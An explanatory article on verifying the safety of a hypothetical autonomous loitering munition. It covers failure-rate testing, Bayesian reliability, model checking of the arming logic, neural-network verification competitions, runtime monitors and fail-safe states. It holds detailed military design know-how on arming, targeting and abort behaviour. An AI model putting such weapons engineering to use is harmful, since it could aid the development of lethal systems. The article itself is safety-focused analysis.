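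1. The testers list what can vary during a mission, such as gusts, sensor noise and the movements of a bus, and estimate how likely each variation is.
2. A search program chooses the variations second by second while the simulator runs the mission.
3. The program earns a large reward if the Lapwing fails and a smaller one for a near miss, and pays a penalty for each unlikely event it used.
4. It uses these scores to choose better variations in the next mission, and repeats the process thousands of times.

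Without the penalty, the program might report that the Lapwing hits a bus when a record gust, a sensor fault and a lightning strike coincide. The penalty steers it toward more likely failures, such as an ordinary gust that could tilt the camera 5 seconds before impact and hide a bus that is just arriving. Engineers can replay that mission and change the design, for instance by having the Lapwing break off any dive in which the camera loses sight of the ground around the truck.

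A targeted search for failures can find one in an afternoon that random missions would take years to produce. If it finds nothing, the system may still have failures that the search missed or the simulator can't reproduce. The search also doesn't give a failure rate, because it uses scenarios chosen to cause failures.

### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate from a deliberately difficult set of simulated missions. Testers make the dangerous condition common, then give each failure less weight to compensate.

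Suppose a bus arrives in the last seconds of a dive on 1 mission in 1,000, and the Lapwing then wrongly continues half the time. The true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated missions, the testers would expect 5 failures, and their estimate of the failure rate would typically be off by about 45%.

Now they simulate another 10,000 missions but make the bus arrive late in half of them. They see about 2,500 failures. Late buses are 500 times as common in the simulation as in real life, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure.

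`estimated rate = (2,500 × 1/500) / 10,000 = 1/2,000`

The typical error is now less than 2%. In general, the weight of each simulated mission is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the simulation.

This precision can mislead people because it accounts only for random sampling error. If late buses actually occur on 1 mission in 100, the true failure rate is 1 in 200, ten times the estimate. The estimate could also be wrong if simulated buses are cleaner and easier to see than real ones. Running a million more simulated missions would reduce the sampling error but correct neither of these problems.

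Live trials can expose such errors, but rarely by counting failures. If the simulator puts the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and the truth is 1 in 100, there is still a 55% chance that 60 live flights will produce no failures. Testers can learn more by comparing simulated and live values of quantities they can measure on every flight, such as recognition scores, position errors and the moment when the camera first detects the bus.

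### What a run without failures proves

If a weapon fails on a fraction p of its missions, its chance of completing n independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers choose n so that a weapon with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

`0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05`

`n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2`

The army therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956. The required number is roughly 3 divided by the rate. At 16 flights a day, the first target takes about six months and the second about five years.

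This result is usually called 95% confidence, meaning that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a weapon that passed has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 missions has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, the Lapwing would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

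Few test figures for autonomous weapons are public, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has released some for software that flies a fighter. Between December 2022 and September 2023, its Air Combat Evolution programme made 21 test flights with AI software in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. After training in simulation, the software started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots did not have to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

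That was an impressive demonstration of what the software could do, but 21 flights are too few to show much about how often it fails. Even 21 perfect flights would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 13% of flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the flights did not all test the same system.

### One failure, four conditions and the wrong mix

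If the Lapwing fails once, the army needs 4,742 trials in total to show the same rate with the same confidence. Before testing, it should choose whether to run 2,995 trials and allow no failures or run 4,742 and allow one. If it extends the test to 4,742 only after seeing one failure in the first 2,995, a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the engineers change the software after the failure, the count should normally start again, because the old trials tested a different program.

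Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. The mistake is plain when the Lapwing attacks the wrong vehicle, but when it breaks off an attack, nobody sees what would have happened if it had continued. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers can use the recorded data to simulate the missing outcome, but the answer then depends on the simulator.

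An overall failure rate is weak evidence about the rate in any one condition. If the army divides its 2,995 failure-free trials equally among clear air, haze, low sun and netting, each condition gets about 749, enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 250. If haze gets 150 trials, they can show only a rate below about 1 in 50. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of the four conditions, the army needs 11,980 failure-free trials.

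The mix of conditions in the trials must also roughly match the mix in real missions. Suppose the Lapwing fails on 1 mission in 5,000 in clear air but 1 in 200 in haze.

| | Share of missions in haze | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 5% | About 1 in 2,300 |
| Real use | 40% | About 1 in 470 |

In real use, this weapon fails at more than twice the permitted rate, but it has a 27% chance of passing all 2,995 trials because the testers mostly flew on clear days. They could correct for this by weighting the results, but only if they had flown enough missions in haze and knew how much haze to expect. A new type of decoy would be harder to correct for, since it would not appear in the trials.

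Test missions can just as easily fail to be independent. If the army flies 300 missions a day for ten days in one valley, it has sampled the weather closer to ten times than 3,000. If one day's conditions can trigger a fault in every munition, the army must count days rather than missions. To show that such days are rarer than 1 in 1,000, it would have to test on 2,995 separate days, over more than eight years. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could lead to "seriously misplaced confidence".

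### Why very low rates are out of reach

The Lapwing's target of 1 in 1,000 is modest compared with the usual civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing alone cannot show that software meets the aviation requirement, for reasons explained in two papers from 1993.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.

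| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to find and remove faults, fit a curve to the improvement and extend it. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as the programmers removed its first few faults. Butler and Finelli extended the curve to their target and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults. Even if the curve held that far, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

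Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing increased the estimated average time between failures less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing will show whether it has.

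The second shortcut is to run several versions of a program and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the versions share weaknesses, two could fail together once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

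The Lapwing's designers similarly multiply the camera's limit of 1 mistake in 1,000 by the 1 in 40 chance of a stray signal to get 1 in 40,000. Testing that rate directly would take about 120,000 encounters with civilian vehicles, while testing the two figures separately takes 2,995 encounters and 119. But the multiplication is valid only if the camera's mistakes are independent of the signals. An enemy who puts a transmitter on a vehicle that already resembles the truck would break that assumption.

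Testing is still useful for the Lapwing. One failure in 1,000 missions of 20 minutes is 3 in 1,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability, and tests can measure rates like that. The hard limits are more difficult to test. To show that the warhead goes live outside the box on fewer than one mission in a million, the army needs about 3 million failure-free flights.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard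 it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by this kind of testing.

### Counting what engineers already know

One reply is that the army already has evidence before the trials begin. Engineers have reviewed the design, tested its parts and perhaps built similar weapons before. Bayesian statistics lets them state a belief based on this evidence and update it with the trial results.

An observer's belief before testing can easily outweigh the test data. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at only 50%. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have expected a million before it.

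Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this danger by requiring little prior belief and interpreting it pessimistically. Suppose the Lapwing's engineers are 90% sure that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The method assumes that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if they are right, and only just above the limit of 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong, because a bad weapon is hardest to detect at that rate.

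The odds that the weapon meets the limit start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which is a 95% probability. Each failure-free mission multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999.

`9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ ≥ 19`

This gives 830 missions. With less initial confidence, the advantage disappears.

| Belief before the trials that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free missions needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
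| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The saving is real, but the 90% belief needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next project succeeds after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, a 90% belief would require eight earlier weapons that all met the 1 in 10,000 target. Testing alone would have taken 29,956 trials to show that just one of them met it.

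A failure also adds more missions to the test under this method. If the engineers accept that no such weapon could have a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a single failure raises the requirement from 830 missions to about 5,400, more than the 4,742 required under the simpler calculation. Salako and Muhammad show that a failure can have an even greater effect when a system can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. Under one set of starting beliefs, a single failure reduces confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. The Lapwing's testers should therefore record wrong attacks and missed trucks separately, and state before testing how rare they think each could be.

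Evidence from one place transfers poorly to another. In Zhao and colleagues' example, 69 million failure-free miles in one city are enough to show that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. Assessors then need another 19 million miles in a second city if they are 99% sure it is no more dangerous than the first, and 170 million if they are only 80% sure. The 170 million is more than they needed in the first city, where they had a strong belief about the car itself.

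*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with the Lapwing's target rate of 1 in 1,000. A vehicle has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting with fewer difficult situations than the old one. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to about 90%, and the starting beliefs limit how much further it can rise. An army that has tested the Lapwing thoroughly over desert would still have to fly many missions over farmland.

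A long record of success can even reduce confidence in the weapon if the assessor doubts that the trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who suspects that one trial's outcome affects the next. The assessor's confidence rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because a long run of successes may only mean that easy conditions have persisted. For the Lapwing, another thousand flights in the same fine summer could provide less evidence than a few dozen in the first week of autumn haze.

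## Mathematical proof and onboard limits

The Lapwing's hard limits are so strict that confirming them by testing would take millions of flights. A mathematical proof can cover every possible mission, including ones nobody would think to fly. But the proof applies to a model of the weapon, such as the transition table or the program code, and doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* therefore recommends combining proof with simulation and physical tests. It also advises using the strongest methods on the parts where failure matters most, so nobody has to prove the whole machine correct. In the Lapwing, those parts are the transition table and the code that switches the warhead on.

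### Following every path through the transition table

Model checking is an automatic search of every state that a model of the weapon can reach. A program starts from the first state and follows every permitted move until it finds no new states. If a state breaks a rule, the program prints the path that led there, which engineers call a counterexample.

Suppose the Lapwing's programmers add a feature that isn't in the transition table. If the onboard computer briefly loses power, it restarts and reloads the last state it saved, so that a loose connector doesn't waste a munition. The software saves each new state immediately, except for Aborted, which it saves a tenth of a second late because it switches the warhead off first.

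The model now has to include both the current state and the saved one, which gives 11 situations.

| Current state | Saved state | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Transit, Searching, Tracking, Asking or Armed | The same | 5 |
| Aborted, in the first tenth of a second | Any of those five | 5 |
| Aborted, after that | Aborted | 1 |

The rule to check is `G (aborted → G ¬armed)`, meaning that once the Lapwing has aborted, its warhead is never live again. The checker finds a way to break it in five moves:

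1. The Lapwing enters the box and starts searching.
2. It finds a truck and starts tracking.
3. All five checks pass, so it arms, saves "Armed" and dives.
4. The operator notices a bus that the camera has missed and orders an abort. The warhead goes off.
5. The power dips before the software saves "Aborted". The computer restarts, reloads "Armed" and resumes the attack.

If the clock had caused the abort, time would still be up after the restart, so the software would abort again. But an operator gives the order only once, and the restarted software has no record of it.

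Flight tests would almost never reveal this fault. If one flight in 100 has a power dip at a random moment in its 20 minutes, the chance of a dip in the tenth of a second after an abort is about 1 in 1.2 million. In practice the chance could be much higher, because the electrical problem that prompted the abort might also cause the dip.

One remedy is to make every restart in the air lead to Aborted. The checker then finds only six situations, and none breaks the rule. The result holds for missions of any length and any number of power dips, because the checker has followed every move out of each situation. The drawback is that a munition is lost every time the power dips.

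Real models are larger. Adding a clock that counts 1,200 seconds and three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the radio link works, turns 6 situations into 57,600, which a computer can still check easily. Including camera images would make the model far too large, because a picture of a million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has 256 to the power of a million possible values. Engineers therefore replace the camera in the model with a single answer, "truck" or "not truck", which may change at any moment. The proof then holds whatever the camera reports, but it doesn't show that any report is correct.

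### From the table to the flight computer

A correct table helps only if the code follows it and nothing else on the computer can interfere. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tried to meet both conditions on real aircraft. Its engineers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

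The helicopter's new software relied on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that its code follows its specification. It keeps programs in separate compartments and controls what may pass between them. DARPA gave a team of professional hackers access to a compartment that handled the camera. They could crash that compartment, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

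The same arrangement in a Lapwing could keep a fault in the camera software from reaching the warhead code. It wouldn't stop a false label, because the camera compartment is supposed to send labels.

Proofs of this kind have taken a lot of work. The original seL4 proof covered about 9,000 lines of code and took about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying a Lapwing with 200,000 lines of code would take more than 400 person-years, which is a good reason to keep the critical part small.

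### Proving a property of a neural network

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which worried people who had to fit it into certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks, together taking up less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict" and "strong left".

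Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, pointed out that such tests cannot rule out faults in a network, because its inputs vary continuously and it may give a wrong answer between two tested points. They instead wrote down ten properties, one of which was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead within a stated range of distances and speeds. Their program, also called Reluplex, searched for inputs that would break a property, and proved the property if it could show that none existed.

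The difficulty comes from an operation called a ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If each ReLU always did only one of these, the network would be ordinary linear arithmetic. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits.

A tiny invented network shows how tools avoid trying them all. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and its output is `y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)`. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each part lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate shows only that y is at most 2. Splitting the problem settles it:

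- If x is 0 or more, the right-hand part is 0 and the left-hand part is at most 1, so y is at most 1.
- If x is negative, the left-hand part is 0 and the right-hand part is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

The leading tools estimate bounds for a whole network in this way and split a ReLU only when the bounds are too loose. Reluplex also delayed splitting as long as possible. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the state of all the others.

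Reluplex proved the "directly ahead" property on all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tried. It also found inputs for which one network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Katz and colleagues had also wrongly assumed that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow. This property was false for 35 networks, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

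None of these proofs shows that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Proving that would also require a model of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The tools have become much faster. For one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network and ran out of time on 4 of the 45. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

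The table gives the 2026 results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on ACAS Xu and four kinds of image network. A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
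| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's contest, which had already included VGGNet16. That network has 138 million parameters, but its size makes the tools look more powerful than they are, because each of its 18 cases concerns one photograph and some let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters but were harder to verify, because their arithmetic is less regular. Many current vision-language models have billions of parameters.

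The traffic-sign result is the most sobering for anyone building a target recogniser. Two of the three networks identified more than 95% of German road signs correctly in ordinary tests. But no tool proved any of the 45 cases across the three networks, and α,β-CROWN found a pixel change that caused an error in 36 of them.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but it then labels fewer pictures correctly. Ladner and colleagues give figures for such networks. "Certified" accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved that no permitted change alters the label. The permitted change is measured in steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

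| Pictures | Permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy score well above 95% on CIFAR-10. An army that insisted on the network whose behaviour can be proved more fully would misidentify more vehicles in ordinary conditions.

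The tools can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than any other, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The vision-transformer benchmark would probably not expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples. Computer rounding is another risk, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that can be checked separately, and a weapons programme should ask for such proofs too.

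AI is making such tools much easier to build. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It came second of 13, settling 3,108 cases in the main contest against the winner's 3,164. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. This will let engineers attempt more proofs, but they will still need someone to state a property worth proving.

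### Pixels and ambulances

Most image proofs concern local robustness. For a picture x and a small number ε, the property is:

`if every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x, then label(x′) = label(x)`

Suppose a tool proves this for a photograph of an ambulance, with ε equal to one step of brightness. The proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look the same to a person. If the ambulance turns slightly or the sun comes out, many pixels change by dozens of steps, and the proof no longer applies. The property also doesn't require the network's label to be correct. If the network labels the original photograph "radar truck", a tool can prove that it gives the same wrong label to every picture within ε of it.

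Some benchmarks replace arbitrary pixel changes with camera movement. In one, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases. But the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a Lapwing flying at 30 metres per second covers in a third of a microsecond.

A more promising approach joins the recogniser to a second network that generates realistic variations. In one benchmark, the second network slants handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples in 8. Someone could try the same with ambulances seen from many angles and in different light. A proof would cover every picture the generator can produce, but no others. Engineers can't prove that the recogniser identifies ambulances in general, because they would need a mathematical definition of every picture that shows one, which nobody can write.

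### A simple program that can take over

A proof made on the ground may depend on an assumption that turns out to be false in the air. The 2021 white paper calls this difference the "reality gap" and recommends further checks during the mission. A runtime monitor is a simple onboard check that overrides the main software when a limit is about to be broken. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out an influential version of the idea in 2001. It has three parts:

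- a complex controller, which may include neural networks and does the job well most of the time
- a simple fallback that engineers can analyse fully, such as "turn away as hard as possible"
- a switch that hands control to the fallback.

The switch must act while the fallback can still succeed. A monitor that waits until the Lapwing has crossed the edge of the box is too late to prevent the failure. The monitor has to act at the last point from which a turn would keep the munition inside, allowing for every delay.

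Suppose the Lapwing flies straight at the edge at 30 metres per second, and its fallback is a turn banked at 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is the speed squared, divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle.

`radius = 30² / (9.81 × tan 45°) = 92 m`

It takes 1 second for the monitor to detect the problem and for the wings to tilt. The position estimate may be wrong by 15 metres, and the operating envelope allows wind of up to 12 metres per second.

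| | Still air | 12 m/s wind from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the delay | 30 m | 42 m |
| Further distance towards the edge during the turn | 92 m | 157 m |
| Position error | 15 m | 15 m |
| The monitor must act at least this far inside | 137 m | 214 m |

The wind adds so much because it keeps pushing the Lapwing outwards during the turn. In still air the munition stops approaching the edge after turning 90 degrees. With a tailwind it has to turn about 114 degrees, which takes 6 seconds.

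A fixed boundary 214 m inside the edge would put about a fifth of the 4 km by 4 km box off limits for normal flight, although the camera could still see into much of that strip. A monitor that used the actual wind and heading would waste less space, but it would be more complex and harder to prove correct. Corners need a separate calculation, because a turn away from one edge can carry the munition over another.

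The specification already requires the Lapwing to be 50 m inside the edge of the box when it arms. That is far too little for a turn, but it may be enough for switching the warhead off, which is a faster fallback. If switching off takes half a second in a dive at 50 metres per second, with the same wind behind, the Lapwing travels 31 m, and the position error brings the total to 46 m. If it took 0.6 seconds, the total would be 52 m and the warhead could still be live outside the box. Engineers therefore have to measure the delay on the real computer at its busiest.

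### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters is probably the most successful military example. The main controller is usually a human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies that path.

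Its designers followed three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low flying. The pilot can also override the system.

The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. The highest published count, on Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* (2026) also credits the system with saving three F-22s. Popular Science reported that in two of the F-16 cases, about six months apart, the pilots had lost consciousness over Nevada. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the Air Force was still upgrading the F-16 version in April 2026, according to Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

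The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those accidents. The laboratory helped develop the system, so its estimate deserves more caution than the count of saves. In each save, an aircraft heading for the ground pulled up, which is unusually direct evidence that a monitor worked.

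The problem also suits a monitor well because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 climbs, and pulling up is nearly always better than crashing.

### Learned controllers inside fixed limits

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew mock dogfights under AI control, has since been used to test learned software together with fixed limits. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer it through 27 intercepts of airborne targets on eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

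The intercepts show that a learned controller can act on real sensor data in flight. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10. The Air Force's account omits the most useful information about the safety rules: how often they activated, how often they did so needlessly, and whether they ever activated too late.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an extra control kit. The engineers left the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. Keeping the learned agent separate makes the system easier to analyse, because engineers can replace it without changing the code that keeps the aircraft flying.

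### When the monitor fails for the same reason

Suppose the Lapwing's main software would break a limit in 1 mission out of 100, and the monitor is unable to act in 1 mission out of 100. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 1 mission out of 10,000.

`0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001`

Now suppose a fifth of the monitor's failures have the same cause as a failure of the main software, such as a false satellite signal that both rely on. The shared cause makes them fail together on 0.2% of missions. Each also fails for unrelated reasons on 0.8%, and those failures sometimes coincide.

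`0.002 + (0.008 × 0.008) = 0.002064`

That is about 1 mission in 480, some 20 times the rate if the failures were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so cutting the monitor's separate failures to a tenth improves the joint rate only to about 1 in 500. Halving the shared failures while the overall rates stay at 1 in 100 improves it to about 1 in 925.

A second copy of the same program would therefore make a poor monitor. A better one runs on its own processor and power supply and uses different sensors. For instance, the Lapwing's monitor could guard against false satellite signals by estimating position from its own motion sensors and switching off the warhead if that estimate differs from the satellite position by more than a set distance.

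### Which limits a monitor can enforce

A monitor needs something it can measure, a clear threshold and a fallback that works in time.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | Can it enforce the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | Yes, with a second clock to catch errors |
| Speed and height | Air pressure and motion | Yes |
| Place | Position, speed and wind | Yes, if an enemy cannot falsify the position unnoticed |
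| Nobody near the target | Camera pictures | Only when the camera detects the people |
| The target is an enemy radar truck | Camera pictures and radio signals | No, it can only compare uncertain evidence |

To enforce the last limit, the monitor would have to identify the target, and a simple program that could do this would make the neural network unnecessary. A second recogniser can catch some of the network's mistakes but may make some of the same ones.

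An army can sometimes rely on a target's location instead of the weapon's ability to recognise it. If scouts have just seen a radar truck in a particular field, the commander can shrink the box from 4 km across to 300 m. The monitor can then keep the warhead disarmed everywhere else, even if the camera labels tractors as radar trucks. Inside those 300 m, the attack still depends on the scouts being right and on nothing else having entered since they looked.

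## Choosing what the weapon does when its software fails

After almost any fault, the Lapwing's transition table moves it to the Aborted state, which turns the warhead off permanently. An aborted Lapwing is still flying at 30 metres per second with explosive on board, and the table doesn't specify where it should fly or come down.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-deadly

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless condition when something breaks. On many trains, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a leak applies them and the train stops. A fail-operational system keeps doing its whole job, usually because a backup takes over at once. Airliners that land themselves in fog need this, since the autopilot can't safely switch off 10 metres above the runway.

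In degraded operation, a system keeps running but does less. For example, a Lapwing whose recognition software has stopped could still circle and send pictures to its operator, with its warhead disarmed.

A fail-deadly system attacks when something fails. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could help launch its nuclear missiles if an attack cut off its leaders. It was meant to deter such an attack. Designers can also make a weapon fail-deadly by accident, as they did with the Lapwing, which reloaded "Armed" after a power dip and resumed an attack that its operator had just aborted.

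When its software fails, a flying weapon can't stop and wait safely, the way a train can wait on its track for hours or a lift can clamp itself to its rails. It will run out of fuel, and its explosive can kill whoever finds it on the ground, even with the fuse off. Engineers therefore look for a safe state in a weaker sense, meaning the least harmful condition available.

### What the weapon could do instead

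| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Quick, and the weapon can still attack later | The target may escape or attack, and the weapon still has to come down |
| Return to the crew | Saves the munition, and engineers can examine it | Brings explosive back to friendly troops and may reveal where they are |
| Loiter | Gives a brief fault time to clear | Uses fuel while the commander's information gets older |
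| Land inert | A gentle landing is unlikely to hurt anyone | Needs flat ground and good control, and the enemy or a child may find the munition |
| Disarm and fall | Works when almost everything else is broken | Nobody chooses the spot, and an unexploded warhead remains |
| Self-destruct | Leaves little explosive to find or technology to capture | Fragments may hit people below, and the device doesn't always work |
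| Divert to a chosen impact point | People can check the place beforehand | Needs steering, fuel and a rough position, and somebody may have walked there since |
| Carry on with the last order | Jamming gains the enemy little | Nobody can recall the weapon |
| Hand over to the operator | A person may see what the software missed | Needs a working link and a person who can take over in time |

Most of these options rely on parts that the fault may have broken. Designers therefore rank the options and have the weapon take the best one it can still carry out. The Lapwing should divert to an empty field that its crew picked from recent pictures. If it can't reach the field, it should come down where it is, with the warhead off.

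Self-destruction would leave less explosive in the field, but outside the box it would break one of the Lapwing's hard limits, that the warhead must never be live there. The designers could make an exception, but they would then have to prove that no fault could trigger it at the wrong moment.

A position error too large for an attack may still be small enough for a diversion. UNITED24 Media's *Jet-Powered Geran-5 and Shaheds Mark a New Phase of Russia's Air Terror* describes how small deviations caused by wind and turbulence add up in a drone that has lost its satellite signal, until it misses its target. Suppose the Lapwing's backup navigation drifts by 10 m a minute. The munition aborts its attack when its error passes 15 m. If it then diverts to a field 3 km away, the 100-second flight adds about 17 m of error. The total of about 32 m is still small enough for it to come down inside a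 field 300 m across.

A camera can slow the drift. Some Ukrainian drones find their position by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

### The Lapwing's safe states

In this table, "divert" means to fly to the chosen field with the warhead off for good.

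| Fault | Before launch | Transit | Search | Final approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost navigation | Don't launch | Divert | Divert | Turn the warhead off, pull up if there is time, and divert |
| Lost link | Don't launch | Fly on, but divert after 5 minutes of silence | Search on and hold in doubtful cases, but divert after 5 minutes of silence | Finish the dive if every check still passes |
| Recogniser failure | Don't launch | Divert | Circle as a lookout with the warhead off, then divert | Turn the warhead off, pull up if there is time, and divert |
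| Processor restart | Repeat every check, then launch | Divert | Divert | Turn the warhead off, pull up if there is time, and divert |

Only the "before launch" column contains a truly harmless state, because the munition can stay in its launcher. It is therefore best to run as many checks as possible on the ground, where a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes rather than the loss of a munition.

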